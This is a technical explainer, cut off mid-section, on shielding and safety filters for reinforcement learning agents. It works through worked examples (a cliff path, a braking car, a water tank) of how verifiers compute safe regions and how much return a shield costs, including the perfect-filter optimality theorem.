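# Long-term planning under verified safety rules: what shielding costs a reinforcement learning agent

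## Planning by reward and acting under fixed rules

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error how to act. At each step the agent observes its situation, picks an action and receives a number, the reward. It tries to maximize its total reward over time, which may mean accepting less reward at the next step. Engineers have used the method for games, robots, driving and trading. Standard reinforcement learning doesn't guarantee safety. The agent will sometimes try a wrong action while learning, which on a physical machine can cause a collision.

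One remedy is to place a shield between the agent and the world. The shield lets safe actions through and blocks or replaces any action that could lead to a forbidden state. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) brought the idea to reinforcement learning from formal methods, the part of computer science that proves properties of programs and hardware. Control engineers developed much the same device under the name "safety filter". Some papers distinguish the two. In *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), a shield works on a simplified, finite version of the environment, while a safety filter works on the original and often continuous states. Both do the same job, so "shield" can refer to either.

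The agent evaluates an action by the rewards that may follow from it, while the shield allows or blocks that action under a single rule that ignores reward. Can an agent keep the benefits of long-term planning when a shield makes the final decision, and if it loses some of them, where are they lost?

### How a distant reward reaches the present choice

The standard model of sequential choice is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability P(s′ | s, a) that action a in state s leads to state s′, and a reward r(s, a). "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, whatever came before. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state, and it may be random. The return is the total reward over time, with later rewards counting for less:

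G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and sets how far ahead the agent effectively looks. Suppose a warehouse robot can make a detour to a charging point. The detour gives a reward of −1 now and lets the robot make a delivery ten steps later for a reward of 10. If the robot skips the detour, it receives no reward. At γ = 0.95, the delivery is worth 10 × 0.95¹⁰, or about 6.0, so the detour has a net value of about 5.0. At γ = 0.7, the delivery is worth about 0.28, which is less than the 1 lost on the detour, so the robot does better to skip it.

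The robot need not work through all ten steps each time it chooses. A value function stores the answer. V(s) is the expected return from state s, and Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in s and following the policy from then on. The two fit together step by step:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ × (the average of V(s′) over the possible next states)

In the example, the first state of the detour is nine steps from the delivery and has a value of about 6.3. The robot compares −1 + 0.95 × 6.3, about 5.0, with zero, and goes to charge. During learning, high values spread backwards from the delivery, first to the state just before it, then to the state before that, until they reach the charger. Some agents also search ahead with a model of the environment, and others rely on stored values alone. In both cases, an estimate of long-run return lets the agent accept a loss now for a gain many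 steps later.

When a rule blocks an action, the loss is the gap between that action's Q-value and the Q-value of the best action still allowed. The immediate reward can be a very poor indicator of that gap. Blocking the detour, for example, spares the robot an immediate penalty of 1 but deprives it of a return of 5.

### A penalty, a budget or a block

Methods of safe reinforcement learning offer quite different guarantees. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Koenighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2024) sorts them into three groups: those that reshape the reward, those that add a second cost function, and those that block unsafe actions while the system runs.

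Suppose a robot carries goods past a cliff and can take one of three paths. The path along the edge has an expected return of 10, a narrow path set back from the edge has 8, and a wide detour has 5. On the edge path the robot falls in 1% of runs, and the expected return of 10 already accounts for the deliveries lost to falls. The other two paths carry no risk of a fall. An agent that maximizes only expected return will take the edge path.

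The simplest fix is to subtract a penalty p from the reward whenever the robot falls. With p = 100, the edge path scores 10 − 0.01 × 100 = 9, which is still more than the narrow path's 8, so the agent keeps taking it. The penalty has to exceed 200 before the agent prefers the narrow path. If the chance of a fall were one in ten thousand, the threshold would be 20,000. The designer therefore needs to know in advance how much extra reward the risky path offers and how likely a failure is, which is usually the hard part.

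In *Safe Value Functions*, Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021) prove that in a deterministic system, any large enough finite penalty for failure makes the best policy safe, and also makes it the best of the safe policies. They add that one often cannot compute the smallest sufficient penalty, and that a very large one can lead to poor exploration or numerical trouble. The theorem also concerns only the policy at the end of learning. A robot that learns about a cliff only through the penalty has to fall before it can learn to avoid the edge. A penalty makes failure unattractive to an agent that has already learned well, but it does not guarantee that any single run will be safe.

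The second approach is the constrained MDP. In the plain terms of *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020), a blog post, this is an MDP with several reward functions, one of which sets the objective while the others restrict what policies can do. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, give the most common version:

maximise the expected return, subject to (expected total cost) ≤ ξ

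Here the designer chooses the cost function and the budget ξ. If a fall has a cost of 1 and the budget is 0.005 per run, the best policy takes the edge in half of all runs and the narrow path in the other half. On average, it earns 9 and the robot falls once in two hundred runs, the most the budget allows.

In general, a better-chosen penalty cannot replace the budget. Below a penalty of 200 the best policy always takes the edge, above 200 it always takes the narrow path, and at exactly 200 the two score equally, so no fixed penalty singles out the half-and-half policy. *ReLOAD* (2023) calls the mistake of treating the two methods as equivalent the "scalarization fallacy". A constrained MDP may require a random policy, whereas an ordinary MDP always has a best policy that is not random. The exception is a budget near one of its extremes, where one of the reward functions dominates.

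The budget limits only the average cost across runs. A policy that breaks a speed limit for one step in every run has the same expected cost as a policy that breaks it for a hundred steps in one run out of a hundred. Oh and colleagues object to constrained MDPs for this reason, since a policy can stay within its budget and still fail catastrophically on a particular run. One can limit the probability of failure instead, but Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, stress that this is a different constraint. The probability of ever entering a forbidden area is at most the expected number of steps spent there, so limiting the expected number to 0.01 also limits the probability to 0.01. The converse is not true. A robot that enters the area in 1% of runs and stays for 50 steps each time meets the limit on probability, but its expected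 number of steps there is 0.5, which is well over the limit of 0.01.

Mestres and colleagues note that established algorithms generally do not guarantee that the agent stays within the budget, even on average, while it is still learning. Their own method partly addresses this with a bound that holds with high probability during training, up to estimation error.

The third approach blocks the action. Oh and colleagues write the requirement as

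Pr(the state is never in the forbidden set, at any time) = 1

and the agent maximises its return among the policies that meet it. In the example the robot cannot step onto the edge path and the best it can earn is 8. The promise now covers every single run, including the first run of training, when the agent knows nothing. It has conditions, though. The robot must start somewhere from which it can stay safe. The model behind the block must be right as well: as Koenighofer and colleagues point out, a shield can keep the system out of every state marked "collision", but it cannot ensure that a camera has recognised the obstacle.

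In the example, a penalty above 200, a budget of zero and a block on the edge all have the same best policy, the narrow path. The three approaches differ for every agent that has not found its best policy, which in practice means every agent in training and probably most agents in use. A learning failure can become a safety failure under a penalty or a budget, but under a block it only reduces return.

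*A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) recommends hard blocks where a single violation is catastrophic, as with a car collision or the voltage limits of a power grid, but warns that they need accurate models and make the agent somewhat too cautious. Softer methods suit training in simulation, rules that express preferences, and violations the system can recover from, such as briefly going a little too fast. The review advises combining the two, with soft shaping of the reward during training and a hard filter at execution.

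### What a shield is

Alshiekh and colleagues require a shield to enforce the rule and to interfere as little as possible, forbidding an action only if it could endanger safety. Designers build the shield before learning starts, from a statement of the rule and a simplified model of how the environment behaves. They do not use the agent's goal or the inner workings of the learning algorithm, so the guarantee does not depend on how well or how fast the agent learns.

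Enforcing the rule requires looking beyond the next action. If a car is heading for a cliff, the brakes may no longer help by the time the next action would carry it over the edge, so the shield has to slow the car much earlier, before anything looks wrong. In general, a shield has to keep the agent out of the forbidden states and also out of any state from which reaching one is unavoidable. The remaining states, from which the agent can avoid every forbidden state forever, form the safe region. The shield allows an action if it is certain to keep the agent inside that region, which a verifier can work out by reasoning backwards from the forbidden states.

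A shield can act before or after the agent chooses an action. A pre-shield gives the agent a list of allowed actions to choose from. A post-shield checks the agent's choice and replaces it if it is unsafe, which is called an override. A shield that blocks few actions is permissive, and a maximally permissive one never interferes with a policy that is already safe. Real shields are often less permissive than this because they rely on conservative models, which classify some safe actions as possibly unsafe, and the shields then block those actions.

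Researchers disagree about how shielding affects performance. Oh and colleagues argue that filtering does not inherently sacrifice return or hinder learning, contrary to what they describe as a common belief, and they prove this for a sufficiently permissive shield. Mestres and colleagues grant that filters can make the combined system safe, but object that filters do not directly address the problem of finding the best policy under a safety constraint. Part of the difficulty is that "the cost of the shield" can mean several different losses.

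### Where the lost return goes

Four returns are enough to separate them: the best that any policy can earn, the best that a safe policy can earn, the best that a policy can earn under the actual shield, and what the trained agent earns under that shield. The gap between the first and the last splits into three parts:

(best return of any policy) − (return of the trained, shielded agent) = price of the rule + over-restriction + learning loss

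The loss from the rule itself is the difference in reward between the best policy overall and the best safe policy. Over-restriction is the further loss from the shield blocking safe actions. Learning loss is the remaining gap between the best policy the shield allows and the policy the agent learns.

In the cliff example, the rule forbids the edge path, which lowers the best possible return from 10 to 8. The shield's model cannot confirm that the narrow path is safe, so the shield blocks that path too and leaves the detour, worth 5. The agent learns to take the detour but follows it imperfectly and earns 4.

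| | Best return available or earned | Loss at this step |
|---|---|---|
| Any policy (edge path) | 10 | |
| Any safe policy (narrow path) | 8 | 2, price of the rule |
| Any policy under this shield (detour) | 5 | 3, over-restriction |
| The trained agent | 4 | 1, learning loss |

Of the total loss of 6, better training can recover at most 1. A model precise enough to certify the narrow path would make another 3 attainable. The remaining 2 cannot be recovered without changing the rule or the environment.

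The equation is true by arithmetic, but its terms can be read as losses only if all four returns use the same environment, starting point and reward, without any penalties that the designer added for training. The shield must also be sound. If an error in its model lets the robot onto the edge path, the best policy under the shield earns 10 and over-restriction comes out at minus 2, so the faulty shield appears to be an advantage.

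The measured loss from following the rule also depends on how the designer wrote the reward. Suppose each fall does 500 worth of damage that the reward leaves out. Then the edge path is really worth 10 − 0.01 × 500 = 5 to the robot's owner, while the narrow path is worth 8. The rule therefore saves the owner 3, even though it loses 2 as measured by the reward function.

Experiments seldom measure this gap directly. They usually compare a shielded agent with an unshielded one after the same amount of training, and the unshielded agent has a learning loss of its own. If it still falls off the cliff often enough to earn only 3, the shielded agent beats it by 1 but remains 6 below the best possible return. A correct finding that shielding improved performance therefore gives little information about how much return the rule itself takes away or how much is lost to over-restriction.

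The equation leaves out the work of building a shield. Someone has to write the rule down precisely and build a model that the verifier can use, and a realistic model may have so many states that computing the shield becomes a serious problem. Checking actions while the system runs also takes computing time, which affects the return only if it slows the agent down. Failures during training are missing too, because the equation compares finished policies. If two agents both reach a return of 8, they score the same even if one wrecked forty robots during training and the other wrecked none.

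## How a verifier decides which actions to allow

The simplest rule layer looks one step ahead. It predicts the state each action leads to and blocks the action if that state is forbidden. Such a layer can approve every step on the way to an accident, which *Human-AI Safety* (2024) describes as the fundamental problem of safety-critical control. To address this, a verifier, the program that computes a shield, runs before the agent starts and finds every state from which an accident is unavoidable.

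### Why a next-step check acts too late

Suppose a car is d metres from a wall and moves v metres per step, where both are whole numbers. At each step the agent changes the speed by −1, 0 or +1, and the car then moves forward by its new speed. It cannot reverse. If d falls to 0 or below, the car has crashed. At d = 6 and v = 3 the agent has these options:

| Change of speed | New speed | New distance | Next-step check | Can the car still stop in time? |
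|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2 | 4 | allows | yes |
| 0 | 3 | 3 | allows | no |
| +1 | 4 | 2 | allows | no |

If the agent keeps the car's speed at 3, the car ends up 3 metres from the wall. Even if the agent then brakes at every step, the car moves 2 metres and then 1 metre, hitting the wall. The next-step check allows the 2-metre move. That leaves the car 1 metre from the wall at speed 2, where the check blocks all three actions, but by then the car will crash whatever the agent does.

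A car that brakes at every step from speed v travels (v − 1) + (v − 2) + … + 1 metres before it stops, which adds up to v(v − 1)/2. A state is therefore safe exactly when

d > v(v − 1)/2

If the condition holds, the car can brake to a stop before the wall. If it doesn't, no other sequence of actions can stop the car in time, because any action except braking leaves it closer to the wall and moving faster than braking would. At speed 3, the car needs more than 3 metres. Braking from d = 6 takes it to d = 4 at speed 2, where it needs more than 1 metre, so a shield allows braking. Keeping the speed takes it to d = 3 at speed 3, which is not more than the 3 metres it needs, so the shield blocks that action.

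At run time this shield makes only one comparison per action, but that comparison covers the whole braking manoeuvre. The agent's value function also includes future penalties, but it discounts them. At γ = 0.7, a penalty of 100 for a crash ten steps away lowers the present value by only about 2.8. The shield treats a crash that the car can no longer avoid the same way whether it is one step away or fifty.

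### Writing the rule as an automaton

One line of algebra is enough to calculate the car's safe region. Most environments are too irregular for that, so a verifier needs a general procedure, which requires the safety rule to be in a form that a program can process.

*Shield Synthesis* (Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues, 2015) introduced shields for hardware designs that are too complex to verify completely. Its example is a traffic light controller where a highway crosses a farm road. The controller may use traffic sensors, pedestrian buttons and elaborate optimization, but it must follow three rules: the two roads never have green at once, both have red when an emergency vehicle approaches, and both are red for a moment before the green light passes from one road to the other.

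A table of forbidden outputs can enforce the rules about double green and emergency vehicles, since each concerns a single moment. The rule about changing over depends on what the lights showed before, so the shield needs a memory. Bloem and colleagues use an automaton for this, a machine with a small number of states that reads the system's behaviour step by step. It has one state for "highway green", one for "farm road green" and one for "both red", plus an error state. If the controller switches green directly from the highway to the farm road, that output would move the automaton to the error state, so the shield has to change it before it reaches the lights.

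Bloem and colleagues recount that some earlier methods for enforcing rules on running programs halted the program at a violation, some inserted or suppressed actions, and some held actions back until they had proved safe. A traffic light can't halt or wait, so its shield must correct a bad output immediately, without knowing what comes next. Permanent red on both roads would satisfy all three rules, so the shield should also change as little as possible, to preserve the many useful things a good controller does that the rules don't mention.

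When Alshiekh and colleagues adapted the method to reinforcement learning, they wrote the rules in linear temporal logic, a formal language with operators for time. G means "always", X means "at the next step" and F means "eventually". The rule for the car is simply G(d > 0). One of their own examples is a hot-water tank that holds up to 100 litres and must neither overflow nor run dry. Its inlet valve wears out if it switches too often, so it must keep each setting for at least three seconds. One half of the valve rule reads

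G((open ∧ X close) → XX close ∧ XXX close)

or, in words: whenever the valve is open and closes at the next step, it stays closed for the two steps after that. Known algorithms translate such a formula into an automaton. For the car, the automaton needs only one state besides the error state, because the rule has no history. For the valve, it has to keep count of the steps since the last switch.

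The translation works for what logicians call safety rules, which say that something bad never happens. Formally, a rule is a safety rule if every violation can be proven from a finite sequence of events, whatever follows. This broad class includes rules about order and timing as well as lists of forbidden states.

### A game against the worst case

The automaton describes the rule, but a verifier also needs an abstraction, a simplified model that covers every way the environment might respond. In the model of the water tank, between 0 and 1 litre flows out each second, and between 1 and 2 litres flow in when the valve is open. The model needs no probabilities, and it leaves out how much energy the heater uses, which the agent has to learn. The verifier combines the model with the automaton, so each combined state records the situation in the environment and the history that matters for the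 rule.

The verifier then treats the combined model as a game between two players. Koenighofer and colleagues present one version in their review for *Communications of the ACM*, the current general account of the method. In this version, the agent picks an action and the environment then picks any response that the model permits. The agent loses if the game ever reaches a forbidden state. Treating the environment as an opponent, although it has no goal, makes the guarantee hold for every response it could give.

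The verifier solves the game backwards:

1. It marks all forbidden states as dangerous.
2. It adds every state in which, for each action of the agent, the environment has some response that leads to a state already marked.
3. It repeats the second step until there is nothing left to add.

In symbols, with D₀ as the set of forbidden states,

Dₖ₊₁ = Dₖ ∪ {s : for every action a, some response e leads from s into Dₖ}

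The states left unmarked form the safe region. Computer scientists call the stopping point a fixed point because another round would change nothing. The amount of computation grows in proportion to the size of the game graph.

For the car with a top speed of 4, the procedure marks the following distances:

| Speed | Marked in round 1 | Marked in round 2 | Marked in round 3 | Safe from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
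| 1 | none | none | none | 1 metre |
| 2 | 1 | none | none | 2 metres |
| 3 | 1, 2 | 3 | none | 4 metres |
| 4 | 1, 2, 3 | 4, 5 | 6 | 7 metres |

The verifier marks no new states in a fourth round, and the last column agrees with the formula. For example, a car at speed 4 and 6 metres can at best brake to speed 3 at 3 metres. The verifier marked that state in round 2, so it marks the car's current state in round 3.

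The shield now allows an action in a safe state if every possible response keeps the system in the safe region. Each safe state has at least one such action, because otherwise the second step would have marked it. A system that starts inside the region can therefore stay there forever. If a fault or a bad starting point puts the system outside the region, the shield has no safe action to offer. Koenighofer and colleagues advise designers to define a fallback for this case, such as braking, landing or taking the least risky action.

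For the water tank, the combined game has 602 states. Solving it produces two thresholds that nobody wrote into the rule. The shield forbids opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres. Once opened, the valve must stay open for three seconds, during which up to 6 litres may flow in and nothing may flow out, so opening it at 94 litres could fill the tank to 100. The shield also keeps the valve open until the tank holds at least 4 litres, because a closed valve stays closed for three seconds and up to 3 litres may drain away in that time.

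In the car example the environment had no choices. Suppose instead that it can make the brakes slip once during a run, which leaves the speed unchanged for that step. A slip is worst at the start of braking, when it adds v metres to the stopping distance. The condition for safety then becomes d > v(v + 1)/2, so the state d = 6, v = 3 is no longer safe. If the model lets the brakes slip any number of times, they can slip at every step, and only a stationary car is safe. Koenighofer and colleagues make the same point about sensors. A model in which sensors never fail is too optimistic, but one in which they may always fail is too pessimistic to be useful, so the usual solution is a rule that tolerates a small probability of failure.

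Alshiekh and colleagues prove that their shield interferes as little as possible, in the sense that it blocks an action only if, in some environment consistent with the model and with everything observed so far, the action creates a chance of a violation that no later behaviour can remove. The action may still be safe in the actual environment. For example, a car with good brakes has to slow down early if its shield's model includes a slip, and it loses return to this over-restriction. If the real environment does something that the model rules out, the construction counts the game as won for the agent, and the safety guarantee no longer holds.

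### Before or after the agent's choice

A verifier can turn the same safe region into either kind of shield. When the car is 4 metres from the wall at speed 2, it may brake or keep its speed but not accelerate. A pre-shield gives the agent the list of allowed actions, {−1, 0}, so the agent in effect works in a smaller MDP without the unsafe actions. Its learning algorithm has to accept such a list. Koenighofer and colleagues note that several common algorithms, including proximal policy optimization and deep Q-learning, have versions that do.

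A post-shield works with any controller, including a finished policy that nobody can inspect or retrain. If the agent chooses +1 in the same state, the post-shield has to substitute −1 or 0. Both are safe, and the safe region doesn't rank them because the verifier computed it without using the reward. In the basic construction of Alshiekh and colleagues, the substitute is arbitrary but always the same.

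An agent under a post-shield has more influence if it submits a ranking of actions instead of a single one. The shield then executes the highest-ranked safe action. If the agent ranks all its actions by Q-value, this is the same action that an agent under a pre-shield would pick with those values. If the agent submits only one action, the shield may interrupt a good plan with a poor substitute. The designer must also decide which action gets credit for the reward that follows, and this choice matters a great deal while the agent is still learning.

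### The same look-ahead in continuous systems

A real car's speed isn't limited to whole numbers, so a verifier can't list every possible state. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods* (2018), Fulton and Platzer used a different method to reach much the same idea as shielding. They wrote differential equations to describe one car following another, then used a theorem prover, a program that constructs and checks mathematical proofs, to show that a set of control choices is safe for all values of speed and distance. Software then turns the proof into a monitor that removes unverified actions from the agent's options.

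In their model the follower may speed up for a control period of T seconds only if the gap left at the end of it is at least

(closing speed at that time)² / (2 × braking strength)

which is the ordinary stopping distance. With a braking strength of 1 this gives v²/2. The car in the earlier example needs the slightly smaller v(v − 1)/2, because it loses a unit of speed before it first moves. Fulton and Platzer add another monitor that compares the observed motion with the equations. While the two agree, the agent may choose only verified actions. Once they disagree, the proof no longer applies, and the agent may try anything, including actions that the model would have called unsafe.

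Control engineers have several methods of their own. Hamilton–Jacobi reachability analysis, as Wang, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions*, explain it, starts from a function l(s) that measures how far state s is from the forbidden set. It then computes

V_safe(s) = the largest value, over all ways of controlling the system, of the smallest l along the path from s

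V_safe is the closest the system comes to disaster if it does everything it can to stay away. It is a value function like the agent's, but it records the worst moment instead of adding up rewards. For the car, V_safe = d − v(v − 1)/2. It is 3 at d = 6, v = 3, and 0 at d = 3, v = 3, where the best the car can do is touch the wall. Calculating V_safe exactly gives the largest possible safe region. A filter can then leave the agent alone until it reaches the region's boundary, where the filter switches to the safest control. This restricts the agent very little, but the motion can be jerky if the agent keeps pushing towards the boundary.

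A control barrier function produces a smoother correction. The designer finds a function h that is zero or positive throughout a safe region and requires every control to satisfy

(rate of change of h) + α(h) ≥ 0

where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. Far from the boundary, where h is large, the margin may shrink quickly. Close to the boundary it may shrink only slowly, and at h = 0 it may not shrink at all. At each moment the filter chooses the control closest to the agent's own that meets the condition. The hard part is to find a suitable h. Distance to the wall won't do, because a car that reaches the wall at speed has no control that stops the distance from shrinking. The function has to include the stopping distance, so the look-ahead goes into its design.

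Other filters simulate a backup policy while the system runs instead of computing a safe region. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon and colleagues, 2026) compares three of them. In one of them, model predictive shielding, the filter simulates the agent's control for one short interval, followed by the backup policy. If the simulated path stays out of the forbidden set and ends in a set of states known to be safe, such as a complete stop, the filter allows the agent's control. Otherwise the backup policy takes over. For the car at d = 6, v = 3, a simulation of "keep the speed, then brake" ends at the wall, so this filter blocks the same actions as the exact shield.

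It does so because braking is the best possible escape there. With a worse backup policy, the filter can block a safe action because the backup would fail, even if the agent would never need it. For example, a car may have to cross a wide railway crossing under a rule against stopping on the tracks. A filter that checks whether the car could drive on for one interval and then brake will predict a stop on the tracks, so it may never let the car cross, even though driving straight over would be safe. Kim and colleagues identify this as a general source of over-caution in such filters. A method called gatekeeper reduces it by testing later moments for switching to the backup policy. It would detect that the car can brake on the far side, provided that it simulates far enough ahead. Kim and colleagues prove that gatekeeper avoids intervening in every state where model predictive shielding does,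 and possibly in more.

### Rules that blocking cannot enforce

Shields of this kind prevent harm but don't ensure that the agent does its task well. In Fulton and Platzer's experiment, a simple learning agent controlled a car following another car. After 100,000 training steps, the monitored agent did not crash from any of the 12,848 starting states tested. It followed the leading car steadily from only 473 of them, and from the other 12,375 it braked too often and fell behind. Without the monitor, the agent crashed from 10,492 starting states, fell behind from 2,284 and followed steadily from 72. (Fulton and Platzer write that the monitored agent fell behind less often, but their table shows the opposite.) The monitor allowed the car to close the gap whenever that was safe, so the monitored agent fell behind because it had learned badly. Without the monitor, it would have crashed from many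 of those states instead.

"The package must eventually arrive" is a liveness rule, which means that something good has to happen at some point. Koenighofer and colleagues classify a rule as a liveness rule if no finite sequence of events can prove that it was violated. However long a drone has hovered, it might still deliver the package later. A safety shield can wait until the last moment at which the agent can still avoid an accident and intervene then, but for a liveness rule there is often no last moment to intervene.

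Suppose the car is standing still 3 metres from the wall and has to deliver a package at a point 1 metre from the wall. It needs three steps: accelerate, keep its speed, brake. The shield allows the car to accelerate, but also to stay where it is at this and every later step, so an agent with a poorly learned policy could stand there forever without the shield overriding it.

A deadline solves the problem by turning the rule into a safety rule. The car breaks "Deliver within five steps" at a definite moment, and a verifier can work backwards from that moment if the state also records the time left. The shield then lets the car stand still for two steps, blocks everything except acceleration at the third, and forces the remaining two moves in the same way. Alshiekh and colleagues used such a rule in the video game *Seaquest*, where a submarine had to surface before its oxygen ran out. However,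 the designer has to choose a sensible deadline, and the added clock makes the model larger. If the environment can delay the agent indefinitely, the agent can't be guaranteed to meet any deadline, so the safe region is empty.

Blocking can also be enough without a deadline if the agent keeps exploring. The shield then blocks only actions that would put the goal out of reach, such as using up a drone's battery before it arrives. Koenighofer and colleagues give the example of an ε-greedy agent, which usually takes the action it considers best but picks a random one with a small probability ε, so it eventually tries every allowed action. If the car's agent always prefers to stand still, or to brake when it is moving, but chooses randomly among the allowed actions in 10% of steps, it reaches the delivery point after 41 steps on average, although three would be enough. The argument doesn't hold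 for agents that stop exploring when their training ends, as many do.

Without a deadline or such an assumption about the agent, the shield has to push the agent towards the goal and may intervene too early. A car that has stood still for ten steps may be stuck, or it may be about to move. If the shield forces the car forward, it may override an agent that would have delivered the package anyway, perhaps at a better time. Koenighofer and colleagues mention that a shield could decide by assigning one penalty to violating the rule and another to interfering, then weighing the two.

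*Follow the STARs* (Anand, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) describes a shield that instead gradually increases the pressure on the agent to make progress. The shield requires a policy that chooses actions probabilistically. It removes unsafe actions as usual, but it also identifies groups of actions that make progress towards the goal and counts the agent's missed chances to take one. Each missed chance raises the probability of those actions, and the count resets once the agent takes one. Suppose the car accelerates from a standstill with a probability of 0.05 and the shield adds 0.1 for each missed chance. After ten missed chances, the shield has raised the probability of accelerating to about 0.53, after rescaling all the probabilities to add up to 1. A threshold eventually removes the unhelpful actions altogether, so the agent can't stall forever.

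The size of the increment determines how strongly the shield interferes. Anand and colleagues prove that a small enough increment keeps the loss of discounted return below any chosen amount, as long as the agent can satisfy the rule from every state. This works because discounted return depends mainly on the early steps, which a small increment barely changes. The agent keeps nearly all of its return because the shield may take a very long time to make it deliver the package. An operator who needs the package soon has to use a larger increment, and the theorem then no longer limits how much return the agent loses.

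## When a shield costs nothing in long-run return

A stronger result holds when the safety rule only forbids certain states and sets no goal. If a shield blocks only unsafe actions, an agent that trains with it can get arbitrarily close to the return of the best safe policy. Oh and colleagues proved this in October 2025, and the paper appeared in the IASEAI conference proceedings in July 2026.

### The perfect filter

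The theorem compares two versions of the same decision problem. In the first, which Oh and colleagues call a safety-critical MDP, the agent looks for the policy with the highest expected return among those that never enter a failure state. An action is safe if it is certain to keep the agent inside the safe region.

In the second version, a shield acts as a function φ that takes the current state and the agent's proposed action and returns the action to execute. Oh and colleagues call it a perfect filter if it has two properties in every state of the safe region:

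1. φ(s, a) is always a safe action.
2. If a is already safe, then φ(s, a) = a.

At 4 metres and speed 2, the car can safely brake or keep its speed, but not accelerate. A perfect filter replaces "accelerate" with one of the two safe actions, and the theorem holds whichever one the designer chooses. A filter that also replaced "keep the speed" with "brake" would lack the second property.

The filtered MDP is the environment as the agent experiences it when the filter is part of it. The agent still has all its actions, including the unsafe ones, but each action has the effects and the reward of whatever the filter executes:

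P_φ(s′ | s, a) = P(s′ | s, φ(s, a)) and r_φ(s, a) = r(s, φ(s, a))

For the agent in the car, the accelerator simply stops working near the wall.

### Why the best returns are equal

Take any policy, however reckless, and run it through the filter. By the first property the car executes only safe actions, so if it starts in the safe region it never leaves. The policy and the filter together therefore form a safe policy in the original problem. They also earn the same return there as the policy earns in the filtered MDP, which counts the rewards and effects of the executed actions. It follows that

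best return in the filtered MDP ≤ best return of a safe policy

Now take any safe policy. An unsafe action might carry the system out of the safe region, and from outside it every policy has some chance of ending in a failure state. A safe policy therefore chooses only safe actions. By the second property the filter leaves all of them alone, so the policy earns the same with the filter as without it. It follows that

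best return in the filtered MDP ≥ best return of a safe policy

Both inequalities can hold only if the two returns are equal.

Oh and colleagues write the argument in terms of value functions. The best safe policy picks the safe action with the highest Q-value in each state. In the filtered MDP the agent picks from all actions, but the actions executed after filtering are exactly the safe ones. Suppose braking is worth 3, keeping the speed is worth 5, and accelerating would be worth 9 without the rule. If the filter turns acceleration into braking, the three actions are worth 3, 5 and 3. The highest value is 5, the same as when the agent can choose only the two safe actions. Because this holds in every state and the discount factor is below 1, the two problems have the same value function.

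The result also covers near-optimal policies. If training produces a policy whose return is within ε of the best in the filtered MDP, that policy combined with the filter achieves a return within ε of the best safe policy's.

The second inequality corresponds to an earlier result. In *Verifiably Safe Exploration for End-to-End Reinforcement Learning*, Hunt, Fulton and colleagues (2020) proved that their way of enforcing constraints preserves all safe policies of the original environment. Oh and colleagues argue that this work did not characterise the largest possible safe region, and so could not establish that the trained agent matches the best safe policy.

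The theorem supports handling safety separately from learning. The verifier needs neither probabilities nor rewards, so an engineer can use one filter for any number of tasks, as long as the dynamics and failure states stay the same. The agent learns the probabilities and rewards from experience, and its algorithm needs no extra term for safety.

### What the theorem assumes

An agent gains from this equality only if it can find a good policy in the filtered MDP. The filtered MDP is an ordinary MDP, so an algorithm that converges on ordinary MDPs also converges here under the same conditions. Alshiekh and colleagues made the same argument for shields in 2017. For example, tabular Q-learning, which stores a separate value for each state and action, converges under conditions such as a suitable step-size schedule and enough exploration. Agents built on deep neural networks, like those in Oh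 and colleagues' experiments, generally have no convergence guarantee, with or without a shield.

The theorem has further conditions, apart from technical ones for continuous states:

| Condition | What can happen without it |
|---|---|
| Every episode starts in the safe region | The filter may have no safe action to return |
| Dynamics and rewards do not change over time | Worn brakes shrink the safe region, and the old filter allows actions that have become unsafe |
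| Rewards stay within fixed limits | The return may be infinite, which makes the comparison meaningless |
| The filter is perfect and does not change | The filter lets failures through, blocks good actions, or alters the effects that the agent has already learned |
| The same filter runs after training | The agent relies on replacements that no longer happen |

The last condition matters because the agent need not learn to avoid unsafe actions. If the filter turns acceleration into "keep the speed", accelerating and keeping the speed are both worth 5 to the agent, and it may learn to choose either. If an operator later removes the filter, the car could accelerate into the wall. Replacing the filter with another perfect filter that turns acceleration into braking would keep the car safe but reduce the value of choosing to accelerate from 5 to 3.

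The theorem also does not cover adding a filter to an agent that trained without one. Gros, Zanon and Bemporad (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Projection on a Safe Set*, consider a common shield that replaces an unsafe action with the nearest safe one. They point out that if training ignored this replacement, the resulting policy is not guaranteed to be optimal, and that the size of the loss probably depends on the problem.

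When a rule depends on past events, Alshiekh and colleagues let the agent observe the shield's state as well as the environment's. In the water tank, whether the valve may close depends on how long it has been open, so an agent that observed only the water level could not tell when closing it would work. If the shield picks replacement actions at random, they also require the probabilities to stay constant. The rule must exclude failure entirely, because the proof does not apply to rules that allow a small risk.

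### The losses that remain

The theorem's benchmark is the best safe policy. In the cliff example, a perfect filter blocks only the edge path, so over-restriction is zero. With a suitable algorithm, the learning loss shrinks towards zero as training continues, and the agent's return approaches the narrow path's return of 8, which is still 2 less than the edge path's.

The claim by Oh and colleagues that filtering does not inherently reduce performance therefore holds only in comparison with other safe policies. The safety rule itself may still reduce performance substantially, and the theorem does not limit the size of that loss.

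The theorem also doesn't limit how long training takes, a question that Oh and colleagues leave to future work. In one experiment by Alshiekh and colleagues, a robot had to visit two regions of a grid while another agent circled in the middle. They built the shield from a precise model, so it had little reason to block safe actions. The robot found the best path when it submitted a ranking of three actions and received no penalty for blocked ones, but it settled on a worse path when it submitted a single action or received penalties. All versions used tabular Q-learning, which should eventually reach the best path under the usual conditions. In the water tank experiment, agents with and without a shield all found an optimal policy, and the shielded agents found it much sooner. A shield can speed up learning by sparing the agent useless failures, or slow it down, for instance by flattening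 the signal that some algorithms learn from.

### When the shield's safe region is too small

Suppose the shield uses a cautious model that classifies only a part C of the true safe region as safe. The agent can stay in C forever from any state in C, and the shield allows an action only if every possible next state lies in C.

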